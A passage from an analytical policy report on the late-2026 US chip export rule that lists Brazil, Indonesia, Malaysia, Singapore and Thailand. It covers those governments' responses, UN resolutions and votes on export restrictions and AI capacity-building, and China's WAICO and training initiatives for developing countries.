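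A public computing project in Brazil may be the first to suffer. The science ministry plans to spend about R$1 billion expanding the country's AI computing capacity through the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing, and may need thousands of processors. The project is meant to make Brazil less dependent on foreign computing infrastructure. Queiroz notes that the rule doesn't distinguish between public and private buyers. The government could therefore have the budget and a supplier and still have to wait for a licence from BIS. Brazilian companies that use Redata, the government's tax scheme to attract data centres, may now also face a licensing delay that their American competitors don't.

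#### Does Pecém explain the listing?

The most common guess is still that BIS chose Brazil because of TikTok's data centre at the port of Pecém. TikTok announced in December 2025 that it would invest more than R$200 billion (about US$38 billion) there.

The explanation only partly works. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, is headquartered in Beijing, so the ownership test and the limit on remote access cover its chip purchases and large rentals everywhere. BIS didn't need to name Brazil to cover either one.

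The listing would close one gap. The limit on remote access exempts commercial recommender systems, which include TikTok's main system for choosing videos. A data centre could install chips under that exemption and later use them to train other models. If BIS was worried about this, requiring a licence for the chips themselves would make sense, though BIS has not said that this was its reason. It would also be a blunt way to deal with one data centre, because every hospital and university in Brazil that wants its own advanced chips needs a licence too.

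Some Brazilians suspect a political motive. Igor Lucena, an economist at the Getulio Vargas Foundation, told Galão (2026), in *Batalha da IA coloca Brasil na mira de Trump*, that the listing reflected American displeasure with Brazil's regulation of large technology companies and with President Lula's criticism of Washington. He thought it might be one of the harshest sanctions the United States had ever imposed on Brazil. The timing is suggestive. The Brazilian Report noted on 17 November that the lower house of Brazil's Congress was about to vote on a bill on big technology companies. But Lucena's theory doesn't explain why four Southeast Asian countries were listed on the same day.

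He expects that without the best chips, Brazil will be limited to AI of low and medium complexity. This seems too gloomy, because even if BIS refused most licences, Brazilian developers could still do advanced work on chips rented from American cloud companies, which are exempt.

The exemption may be less valuable than it looks, though. President Trump has threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad, according to Galão (2026) in *Governo Trump restringe venda de chips e ataca agronegócio do Brasil*. Such a tax could discourage the companies that BIS has exempted, and planned investments in Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo might not go ahead.

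Brazil has been more combative on tariffs. It asked the WTO to investigate this year's American tariff increases on Brazilian goods. Washington blocked the first request on 24 November, and Brazil planned to resubmit it in December, when one country could no longer block it alone. The complaint doesn't cover chips, though some accounts treat it and the chip rule as a single dispute. It shows that Brazil is willing to bring a case against the United States. If Brazil hasn't brought one over chips, the more likely reasons are the WTO's national security exception and the fact that BIS will decide on Brazil's licences.

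### Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand

Singapore is one of the world's richest countries, so its treatment is weak evidence about poverty or development. Its government has mostly cooperated. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. It also responded to the suspicion that chips were reaching China through Singapore by explaining that many Nvidia customers have their invoices sent to Singapore, but products physically delivered there made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Since then, Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed alongside the American authorities.

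Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has said that Singapore is working with the United States on enforcement of chip controls. He has also publicly rejected American claims about Singapore's "excess capacity", which a Straits Times headline described as "misguided and wrong". That rebuttal apparently concerned an American trade investigation into manufacturing in Singapore and other economies, so it isn't evidence of his view of the chip rule.

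Indonesia and Thailand face the same licence requirement, but the projects at stake differ. Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would invest US$1.7 billion in cloud and AI in Indonesia over four years. As an American company, it needs no licence for the chips. One of the larger projects in Thailand is TikTok's plan to spend about US$3.8 billion on data hosting, which the country's investment board approved in January 2025. The rule will make that kind of project harder. Washington's November blacklist also included a Megaspeed affiliate in Thailand.

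Indonesia and Thailand had both promised to cooperate with Washington on export controls before BIS listed them, Indonesia in a joint trade statement in July 2025 and Thailand in one that October. Malaysia went further, signing a trade agreement that October that committed it to align with American export controls. BIS still listed all three. It could answer that promising to cooperate is different from enforcing controls, and that the Megaspeed case shows why the difference matters. But governments will probably take the listings into account when deciding whether to make further concessions.

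### India

The AI Diffusion Rule put India in the second tier in January 2025, with the same national cap as much smaller countries. Shekhar thought this made little sense for a strategic partner of the United States. India belongs to the Quad, a security partnership with the United States and two of its allies, Japan and Australia, which were both in the first tier. He also mentioned suggestions in the press that India should use its enormous datasets to bargain for better access to processors. These industry and media views were considerably sharper than the government's public statements.

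India's government mostly negotiated. A month after BIS published the rule, Prime Minister Modi and President Trump issued a joint statement in Washington. They promised to cooperate on access to AI processors and asked companies in both countries to prepare a plan for large American-built AI infrastructure in India. They also accepted that the technology needed protection and controls. The statement included no US commitment to lift India's cap.

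Three months later BIS stopped enforcing the rule in any country, so the question was no longer urgent. Indian diplomacy may have contributed to that decision, but so may Nvidia, the Gulf states and several European governments in the second tier. India continued to negotiate with the United States. In February 2026 the two countries announced a framework for a trade deal that mentioned increased trade in graphics processors, and India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains.

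India was not among the five countries listed in November. Its good relations with Washington may have helped, and it also has fewer Chinese tenants to concern BIS. India banned TikTok in 2020 and has screened Chinese investment closely since then. Much of the money at stake in India is also American. Besides the Google project mentioned earlier, Microsoft announced a US$17.5 billion investment there in December 2025.

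### African governments and the African Union

Most African governments have had less reason to negotiate over licences, because their countries face no general licence requirement. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped their chip imports, but few were likely to reach the cap of 50,000 H100s by 2027. In March 2025, before the rule was due to take effect, the pan-African company Cassava Technologies announced that it would install Nvidia processors in South Africa. Its first order was for a few thousand, well within the cap.

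Africa's main continental documents concentrate on building capacity at home. The African Union adopted a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, six months before the AI Diffusion Rule. It calls for investment in infrastructure, data and skills, and for rules to limit AI's risks. A declaration from a summit in Kigali in April 2025, about six weeks before the caps were due to take effect, is best known for proposing a US$60 billion fund for AI in Africa. These priorities fit the evidence on what keeps compute out of African countries, but they are of little help to Sudan or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where BIS would presumably refuse a licence for advanced chips even if a fund could pay for them.

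### Who bargains and who protests?

Governments that expect large deliveries of American chips tend to bargain for them, and the Gulf states have gained the most. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised one company in Saudi Arabia and one in the United Arab Emirates each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Vietnam has repeatedly asked Washington to remove it from the restrictive country groups. Its government announced in February 2026 that Trump had promised to do so, but Vietnam is still in group D:1.

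India's history supports the idea that a government's language depends partly on what it stands to gain or lose. Jaswant Singh wrote about "nuclear apartheid" in 1998, shortly after the United States imposed sanctions on India for its nuclear tests. In 2025, when India wanted processors and data centres from American companies, its prime minister signed a joint statement. Much else had changed by then, including India's relations with China, so the comparison is only suggestive. Iran, which has little to gain from conciliating Washington, was still using the phrase in 2005, when President Ahmadinejad denounced nuclear apartheid at the United Nations.

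But several cases do not fit this pattern well. Brazil has a US$38 billion project and a national supercomputer at stake, yet its relations with Washington have been getting worse, and talks that began in September have produced little. China has the most at stake, and it both bargains and protests. Most African governments have few advanced chips and could protest with little risk, but few of the controls apply to them, so they have less to protest about. A country's wider relationship with Washington seems to matter at least as much as the number of chips it hopes to buy.

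Malaysia has asked its data centres to comply and, in the same week, told Washington that US demands are impractical. Anwar's and Johari's arguments have been about jobs, investment and missing records, and the statements reported between 12 November and 6 December contain no accusation of apartheid or colonialism. Lula has used stronger language about AI in general. At a summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, he warned that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. He was speaking about AI governance, more than a year before BIS put Brazil on its list.

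A joint ASEAN objection would be safer for each member than protesting alone, since Washington would find it harder to single one out. But Singapore and Malaysia compete for data centres, and either might prefer a private exemption to a common position. BIS is still accepting comments on the rule, so all five governments can formally ask what they would have to do to get off the list.

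## What have UN bodies and groups of developing countries said?

Developing countries criticise technology restrictions more readily in joint texts than on their own. At the United Nations, sponsors of such texts have left out any mention of export restrictions when they wanted American support, and more than fifty countries have voted against texts that included it. The General Assembly has adopted both kinds of text, but neither obliges the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to change its rules.

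### The 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building

On 1 July 2024, the 193-member UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution drafted by China, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (resolution 78/311). Capacity-building is the UN's term for helping countries acquire skills, infrastructure and institutions. The resolution had more than 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

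Most of its 15 operative paragraphs encourage things that few governments would oppose. The Assembly asks:

- states to include AI in their national development plans, and the international community to increase financing and technical assistance;
- states to "lift obstacles", for instance by widening access to infrastructure, knowledge and skills;
- developed countries, and developing countries that can afford it, to share knowledge, train people and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms";
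- states to weigh the benefits and risks of open-source AI and to enable fair competition in the AI market;
- UN agencies to provide tailored help within their existing mandates and resources;
- the Secretary-General to report on the challenges developing countries face.

The resolution does not mention chips, compute or export controls. Its preamble attributes the AI divide mainly to poor connectivity and a lack of skills, which fits the evidence on why most poorer countries lack compute. It also notes with concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" could hinder the development of AI. Governments can read this as a reference to the chip controls only if they consider those controls illegal.

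The phrase China has emphasized most is in paragraph 6, where the Assembly calls on the international community to provide a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" across the life cycle of AI systems. Critics of the chip controls can draw considerable support from this wording. The preamble defines the life cycle to include sale and procurement, as well as design and use, and the November 2026 rule exempts American companies, which is discrimination in the ordinary sense of the word.

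Washington could also use the wording in several ways to argue that its chip controls don't conflict with the resolution. Paragraph 6 concerns AI systems, and a processor is only a component of one. The Assembly addresses its request to "the international community", so no particular government is responsible for meeting it. The paragraph covers only "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, and BIS could argue that it checks buyers to keep AI secure. The resolution also excludes military uses of AI, and the stated reason for the chip controls is largely military.

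#### How each side read it

Ten days before the vote, the US Treasury proposed restricting and monitoring American investment in Chinese AI, semiconductors and quantum computing. At a press conference on the day of the vote, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, called these measures sanctions, asked Washington to lift them and said that they did not foster an inclusive business environment, ABC News reports. He also thanked the United States for its positive role in the negotiations.

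Fu's example was a rule on investment in China, not on chip sales to Africa or Latin America, and the AI Diffusion Rule came six months later. Citing paragraph 6 against the treatment of Brazil or Malaysia therefore extends his argument. The extension is reasonable, since requiring a licence for hardware affects a business environment at least as directly as limiting investment does, but the Assembly did not debate it in 2024.

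The United States could support the resolution because doing so required little of it. The resolution wasn't binding and named no American measure. It called for technology transfer on mutually agreed terms, so a company or government could decline to transfer anything. The United States was also returning a favour, since China had been among the 123 co-sponsors of the Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States led and the Assembly adopted in March 2024. China's text repeats the central phrase of the American one, "safe, secure and trustworthy". If the United States had refused its support, it would have been opposing help for poor countries over a text that required nothing specific of it.

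Not all developing countries saw the resolution as being about American restrictions. Carlos Correa is executive director of the South Centre, a policy research organisation in Geneva whose members are developing-country governments. In *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building*, Correa (2024) quotes the phrase about the business environment together with the resolution's support for open-source software, and calls this crucial because open models can help developing countries build their own AI. His list of obstacles to carrying out the resolution includes diverging national interests and unequal resources but not export controls, although BIS had by then been applying them to several dozen countries for nine months.

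### China's resolutions on peaceful uses

China openly criticises export restrictions in a separate series of resolutions in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The resolutions are all titled *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*. The term "peaceful uses" comes from the nuclear treaties, under which states that give up nuclear weapons are supposed to keep access to nuclear technology for electricity and medicine. China applies the same principle to technology in general.

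The UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) was the first resolution in the series. In its preamble, the Assembly notes with concern that "undue restrictions on exports to developing countries" persist. The resolution came ten months before BIS imposed the first AI chip controls, so it can't have been a response to them. The UN Secretary-General's report of the same title, dated June 2022, also predates the controls, by four months. It collects member states' views on such restrictions, which the resolution had requested. China was already making this complaint before the chip controls became a prominent example of it.

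The main operative paragraph urges all states to promote cooperation on materials, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes, and in particular:

> "not to maintain any restrictions incompatible with the obligations undertaken"

The UN General Assembly First Committee's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024) contains the same clause word for word. The clause is close to circular, because it only calls on states to drop restrictions that they have already promised not to keep. The treaties named in the resolution deal with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and none of them guarantees access to AI processors. The clause also applies "without prejudice" to states' non-proliferation obligations, and BIS justified its first chip rule partly by citing China's weapons of mass destruction. To use the clause against the chip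 controls, a government would have to show that they breach some other commitment, such as one under trade law, which leads back to the unresolved question of the WTO's security exception.

The text became sharper in its preamble. By 2024 the wording had changed from restrictions that persist to restrictions that are "undue and increasing". China had also added a reference to "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law" and a sentence on the sovereign equality of states and the right to development, the two principles on which Shivam Kumar bases his legal case against the AI Diffusion Rule.

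China softened the wording elsewhere. The 2021 resolution called for the groups of countries that coordinate export controls to be open to every state and to ensure that "no restrictions" limit developing countries' access to the technology they need for sustainable development. The 2024 text calls only for the groups to be inclusive and impose "no undue restrictions". A state with its own export controls can accept the 2024 wording much more easily.

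#### Was the latest vote overwhelming?

The UN General Assembly adopted the first resolution on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, according to its voting record. It adopted the second, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022), on 7 December 2022. Its records show that the third passed on 2 December 2024 by 105 votes to 53, with 24 abstentions.

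China's resolution gained 27 votes between 2021 and 2024, while the number of votes against it stayed at 53. Abstentions fell by eight, and 19 more countries took part in the vote. The resolution therefore seems to have gained support mostly from countries that had previously abstained or not voted, and little from the United States and its allies.

The First Committee approved the fourth version on 30 October 2026 New York time, and the full Assembly adopted it on 3 December (4 December in Beijing). According to the Chinese foreign ministry's summary in the financial news outlet Yicai (2026), the text asks states to avoid restrictive measures inconsistent with their international obligations, so the operative clause has evidently changed little.

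A headline from the Korean-language service of the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) calls the result overwhelming, and the state news agency Xinhua (2026) writes of a high vote, but neither gives a count. In 2024, yes votes made up 58% of the votes recorded, or about two-thirds excluding abstentions. That is a solid majority, but UN resolutions often pass by much larger margins. In November 2026, for example, a committee approved a text on sand and dust storms by 179 votes to three. If the December vote was like the one in 2024, "overwhelming" is an exaggeration.

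The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, then linked the resolution to AI, a link missing from the earlier texts. He told reporters that AI was developing fast while the gap between North and South widened, and that the resolution set out specific demands for lifting improper restrictions. He said the vote showed that abusing export controls and building a technological "iron curtain" were unpopular, Xinhua reports. BIS had published its November rule less than three weeks earlier, but the committee vote came before the rule, so governments had mostly settled their positions without it.

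### How developing countries voted on export restrictions

On 6 November 2024, the UN General Assembly First Committee voted on the whole text (102 to 53, with 25 abstentions) and separately on the preamble's paragraph about undue export restrictions. That paragraph got only 87 votes, with 53 against and 22 abstentions. The record of the two votes shows which governments were prepared to criticise export restrictions specifically and which merely supported peaceful cooperation.

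| Country | Paragraph on export restrictions | Whole resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand | For | For |
| Egypt, Nigeria, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, South Africa | For | For |
| Brazil, Singapore | Abstained | For |
| Iran, United Arab Emirates | Abstained | For |
| Kenya, Vietnam | No vote recorded | For |
| Chile, Mexico, Philippines | Abstained | Abstained |
| India | Against | Abstained |
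| Argentina | Against | Against |

All five countries that BIS put under a licence requirement in November 2026 had supported the resolution as a whole two years before. Three of them, including Malaysia, which promised in 2025 to align with American export controls, had also supported the paragraph criticising export restrictions. Brazil, whose commentators have since been among the angriest about the chip rule, had abstained on that paragraph. These votes came before both the AI Diffusion Rule and the November rule, and Brazil might vote differently today.

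A government that abstained may still have objected to the controls. Iran, which faces some of the strictest controls in the world, abstained on the paragraph but voted for the resolution as a whole. The Philippines and Chile may have wanted to avoid taking sides between the United States and China. A government could also have agreed with the complaint but disliked the sentence, which combines export restrictions, coercive measures and an accusation against the non-proliferation groups.

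India's vote is the most surprising, because India has long complained about being denied technology and once spoke of "nuclear apartheid". The most likely explanation is that its position has changed. The paragraph accuses some states of imposing restrictions through the groups that coordinate export controls. India has joined three of the four main groups since 2016 and now helps decide what they control, though China has kept it out of the fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India had little reason to help China attack arrangements that it had worked for years to enter.

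In 2024, China had 34 co-sponsors for the peaceful-uses text, compared with more than 140 sponsors for its AI resolution four months earlier. Eight of the 34 are developing countries on today's D:5 list: the Central African Republic, Cuba, Eritrea, Nicaragua, Somalia, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. Nigeria, Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda, which face no arms embargo, also co-sponsored it. The criticism therefore extended beyond embargoed governments, but only a minority of developing countries chose to lead it publicly.

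### The Russian draft of November 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the United States had stopped joining even mildly worded UN texts. In November 2025 it and Argentina cast the only votes against a resolution on information technology for sustainable development, according to the voting record of the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI, with the United States "strongly objecting", according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The Trump administration has rejected UN involvement in AI governance in general, so China probably could not win consensus again, as it did in July 2024, even if it avoided the subject of chips.

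Russia then introduced a draft on AI governance in the Second Committee. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, in a vote the UN reported on 25 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The figure of 47 abstentions comes from the UN's press release, while Russian reports give 42.

The draft was formally meant to review two new UN bodies after their first year. These were the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and others. The Russian parliamentary newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026) describes 13 paragraphs that make the UN a venue for discussing non-military AI and call for respect for human rights throughout the life of AI systems. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft.

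The Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026) lists the parts that matter most to developing countries as technology transfer, stronger technological capacity, linguistic and cultural diversity, "digital sovereignty" and closing the digital divide. None of these accounts mentions a provision on chips or export licences. Technology transfer could include hardware, but a state can support it in principle and still refuse a particular sale.

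#### Why the US and the EU voted against it

The recorded objections are mostly about procedure and wording. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. It was probably referring to open-source AI, since RAPSI reports that some delegations had accused Russia of paying too much attention to open-source AI. They had also accused Russia of setting up parallel negotiations and of quoting selectively from the summary by the Global Dialogue's co-chairs.

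Ireland objected on the EU's behalf that the text went against an earlier commitment, and that it was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy whose substantive talks had not yet started. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The United Kingdom said the vote itself proved that the text lacked consensus.

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, gave a different account. He said that several states opposed giving priority to helping developing countries and didn't want the text to express concern about technology being concentrated in a few companies and states. He told the Russian state broadcaster Vesti (2026) that supporters wanted to build their digital future without being dictated to. In Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), he accused Western countries of looking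 for pretexts to delay decisions, especially on technology sharing.

The 2025 vote on information technology is some evidence against Chumakov's explanation, at least for Europe. No EU member voted against that text or abstained, and the United Kingdom voted for it. European governments will evidently support UN resolutions on technology for development when they accept the process. The explanation is more plausible for the United States, which had also voted against the 2025 text. Western governments also had an obvious reason to deny Russia a diplomatic success during its war in Ukraine, whatever the draft contained.

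#### How developing countries split

Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran, Mexico and Qatar voted for the draft. Mexico added that everyone should respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Cuba argued that developing countries need a meaningful part in creating AI and writing its rules. Paraguay voted against. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for developing and least developed countries to participate meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue, EconoTimes reports.

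Zambia's objection deserves more attention than it will probably get. A country with an equal right to speak about AI may still be unable to pay for a delegation, and neither the Russian draft nor an end to every chip control would fix that.

RAPSI quotes the Russian mission as saying that most states interested in developing their own digital capabilities supported the draft. The vote count makes this claim doubtful. The draft received 79 votes in favour, and the Group of 77 (G77), the developing countries' caucus, has 134 members, so at least 55 of them abstained, voted no or stayed away. By contrast, developing countries voted nearly as a bloc for a text on international trade and development, which the committee approved the same day by 134 votes to three, with Argentina, Israel and the United States against.

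Governments did not vote consistently for or against the critics. India opposed the Chinese paragraph on export restrictions in 2024 and supported the Russian draft in 2026. Zambia supported China's peaceful-uses resolution as a whole and abstained on Russia's draft, while Mexico did the reverse. The texts contained different demands, so these votes aren't contradictory, but it is risky to treat either total as a count of the countries that oppose American chip controls.

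### Where UN texts do mention compute

The Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus in September 2024 as an annex to its Pact for the Future. The Compact goes further on compute than resolution 78/311, with governments promising to promote partnerships that widen access to open AI models, training data and compute, and to help developing countries build capacity in high-performance computing. It doesn't ask any government to stop restricting chip exports, which helps explain how the United States and China could both accept it.

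The Compact also led to the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, which the Assembly set up in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Its mandate includes capacity-building and open-source AI, so delegates can easily raise access to compute there. But it ends in a co-chairs' summary, not commitments negotiated by governments, and the dispute over how Russia quoted that summary shows how little authority such a document has when governments disagree.

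### The G77, BRICS and the AI Impact Summit

The G77 has used stronger language than the whole UN membership could agree on. At a summit in Havana in September 2023, the group rejected technological monopolies that hold back developing countries. Its leaders declared that states which dominate information technology should not use their advances for "containment and suppression" of other countries' legitimate development. They also called for an open, fair, inclusive and non-discriminatory environment for science and technology. China put almost the same phrase into resolution 78/311 ten months later.

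The declaration is probably the closest that developing countries have come, as a group, to condemning the chip controls, though it names neither the United States nor chips. It came 11 months after the first American rule and a month before BIS extended the controls beyond China. Beijing often uses the word "containment" about American policy, and Cuba, the host, has been under an American embargo since the 1960s, so both had reasons to want the word in the text.

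The G77 also regularly sponsors a resolution against unilateral economic measures that coerce developing countries. The UN General Assembly's Second Committee recommended the latest version to the Assembly in 2025. The resolution was written with sanctions in mind, and it is debatable whether chip licensing counts as coercion. Refusing a licence only to stop chips from being diverted would hardly qualify, but threatening to punish governments that tolerate evasion comes closer.

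BRICS, a smaller group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a leaders' statement on AI governance at its summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. The statement puts the UN at the centre of AI governance and stresses digital sovereignty, the right to development and fair access to technology. It does not single out American chip controls, which would have been difficult because the members' interests differ so much. Russia and Iran are under heavy sanctions, whereas India and the United Arab Emirates were negotiating for American chips at the time.

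India had to strike a similar balance when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the same month it joined Pax Silica. Wider access to AI resources, including compute, was one of the summit's main themes. The United States and China both endorsed the summit's declaration, which was accompanied by a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI. India could get both powers to sign because it asked for access and did not raise restrictions, as China had done in July 2024.

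### What the texts oblige anyone to do

Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can make binding decisions about the UN's own affairs, such as its budget, but can only make recommendations to governments. The firmest instruction in resolution 78/311 is therefore to the Secretary-General, who had to produce a report "within existing resources". The peaceful-uses resolution of 2021 likewise led to a report. The 2024 version encourages states to keep talking and perhaps draw up guiding principles, and it puts the subject back on the agenda two years later.

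The Russian draft has even less force for now, because a committee's approval is only a recommendation to the full Assembly, which is due to consider the draft in December 2026. Declarations by the G77, BRICS and the AI summit are political statements. If BIS refused a Malaysian company a licence, the company could not use any of these documents to win a case in an American court.

Repeated resolutions can help create binding customary law if states widely follow a rule and accept that they are legally obliged to. The General Assembly had declared many times that using nuclear weapons was illegal, but the International Court of Justice found in a 1996 advisory opinion that these resolutions had not established a rule, partly because so many states had voted against them or abstained. The peaceful-uses series has the same weakness. The 53 countries that opposed it in 2024 include the United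 States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which together control much of the equipment and design on which advanced chips depend. A customary rule against export restrictions could hardly form while the main exporters reject it.

The resolutions can make American policy more awkward to defend. In their comments on the November rule, the five listed countries could cite paragraph 6 of a resolution that the United States supported. BIS would then have to either ignore the point or explain how a licence requirement that exempts American companies is compatible with a non-discriminatory business environment.

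## What is China's part in the critique, and what does it offer instead?

China is the main target of the chip controls, and it drafted the UN resolutions that come closest to condemning them. Its government claims to speak for developing countries and offers them an alternative to American technology. So far that alternative consists mostly of training, AI models and telecommunications networks, and it is weakest in the advanced chips that the controls restrict.

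### Whose objection is it?

When Chinese officials address developing countries, they present American restrictions as harmful to those countries. People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, wrote in July that certain countries were turning technology and standards into security questions, and that technical barriers made it hard for developing countries to take part in AI on fair terms. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his speech at the Shanghai conference that month, Xi (2026) called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. In *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu (2026) warned that AI must not become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy".

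Beijing has an obvious reason to present its complaint about the controls as one shared by developing countries. Washington can dismiss a complaint from its military rival as self-serving more easily than it could dismiss one from Senegal. China also calls itself a developing country, and speaking for the others helps it win votes at the UN and customers for its companies.

China and other developing countries do want the same thing on some rules. The ownership test applies to a Zimbabwean company abroad just as it applies to Alibaba. Malaysian data centre operators want Chinese tenants, so a looser limit on remote access would help both.

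China's interests sometimes differ from those of the other countries affected by the controls. BIS listed Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries because of the risk of diversion, and the buyers it worries about are mainly Chinese. A Malaysian hospital waiting for a licence can blame Washington for a blunt rule, but also the smugglers and their Chinese customers. The January 2026 change on the H200 showed that relief for China doesn't necessarily help anyone else.

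Chinese chipmakers may even gain when American controls hit third countries. The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) appeared on 26 November, a week after the new rule took effect. Huawei could win any orders that Nvidia loses in the region.

Beijing also wants a special role for itself. Foreign minister Wang Yi told American visitors in October that China and the United States had the ability and responsibility to develop and govern AI together, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He wanted rules that apply to everyone, but a system that starts from an agreement between the two largest AI powers would change little for Kenya.

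Some Chinese scholars are more careful than the officials about treating developing countries as one bloc. In *The Divided South*, a report for Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) list four inequalities that divide developing countries from one another. One is in chips and compute, which they consider the threshold for entry to AI.

### The Group of Friends and the training programmes

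China and Zambia launched the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building at the UN in December 2024. This informal group of governments meets to discuss training and technical help. Representatives of more than 80 countries, including the United States, France and the United Kingdom, came to the first meeting, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*. Attending did not commit them to anything, and the United States still supported capacity-building at the time.

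Fu says that the group has gone "from strength to strength", but the numbers are more modest. *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (Fudan University, 2026) counts more than 120 representatives from over 50 countries and organisations at the May 2026 meeting where he said this. Fu reported four open meetings and three workshops in China, with nearly 200 participants in total. A year earlier, a speech on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had put attendance at two seminars at more than 180. Unless the two speeches counted different things, the third workshop added fewer than 20 people.

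Xi made three larger promises in Shanghai:

- 5,000 places for developing countries in AI training and seminar programmes over five years;
- centres for AI applications with six regional groups, among them the African Union, ASEAN and the Arab League;
- an AI weather-warning system called MAZU for 30 countries.

The first promise comes to 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight for each member of the G77. That could matter in a country with a few dozen specialists, but it won't close a shortage of technicians. According to a Xinhua commentary (2026), China began on the third promise during the conference by giving Djibouti a new version of MAZU, which provides flood and storm warnings. The warnings are useful, but Djibouti gets an application and not the capacity to build its own.

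The plan behind much of this work dates from September 2024 and covers infrastructure, industrial uses, training, data management and security, according to Global Times (2025). China released a progress report on it in October 2026 at a forum in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing. Nearly 400 people took part in the forum (Hu, 2026, *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area*). Commenting on the report, the foreign ministry said every country has a right to "the foundational capabilities for independent AI development", according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). Xinhua's article gives no figures for data centres or processors delivered. Meeting the ministry's principle would also mean that countries did not need China's permission to use their AI capabilities.

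### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is China's most ambitious project in this field. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more joined soon afterwards. SESEC, an office that represents European standards bodies in China, gives the full list in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

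Sorting the 37 members by their position under the American chip controls in December 2026 gives a mixed picture:

| Licence for advanced AI chips? | WAICO members |
|---|---|
| Yes, as D:5 countries | Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Russia, Sudan, Venezuela |
| Yes, as D:1 or D:4 countries | Cambodia, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
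| Yes, by name since November 2026 | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia |
| No general requirement | Algeria, Brunei, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Dominica, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, Serbia, South Africa, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |

Twenty-two of the 37 signatories need licences, but 15 don't, so resentment of the controls can't be the only reason for joining. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia signed four months before BIS listed them. India, Egypt, Nigeria, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not sign, and several of them were courting American suppliers.

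WAICO will have a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out, though it had not settled its leadership when SESEC wrote. SESEC lists WAICO's priorities as capacity-building, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, adds harmonising technical standards. Neither account mentions a fund or a stock of chips for members.

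The standards work may matter most. Once a country's ministries buy systems built to Chinese specifications, further Chinese equipment will be compatible and other equipment may not be. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the spread of Chinese-led standards. SESEC has a stake in raising this concern because European standards bodies compete with Chinese ones, but WAICO's members are largely countries with little technical capacity to challenge those standards.

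Opinions also differ on how WAICO relates to the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which summarises a report by the Chinese magazine Caixin, calls it an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN system. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of China's earlier proposals and said that every nation needs a seat at the table.

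### Models, cheap cloud and state loans

Open-weight models have spread further than any other part of the Chinese offer. Their downloads had passed 10 billion by July 2026, according to an earlier Xinhua article (2026). That figure doesn't show how many people use the models, since automated systems can download the same one many times. Xinhua doesn't say how many downloads came from developing countries, and the customer it describes is Airbnb, an American company.

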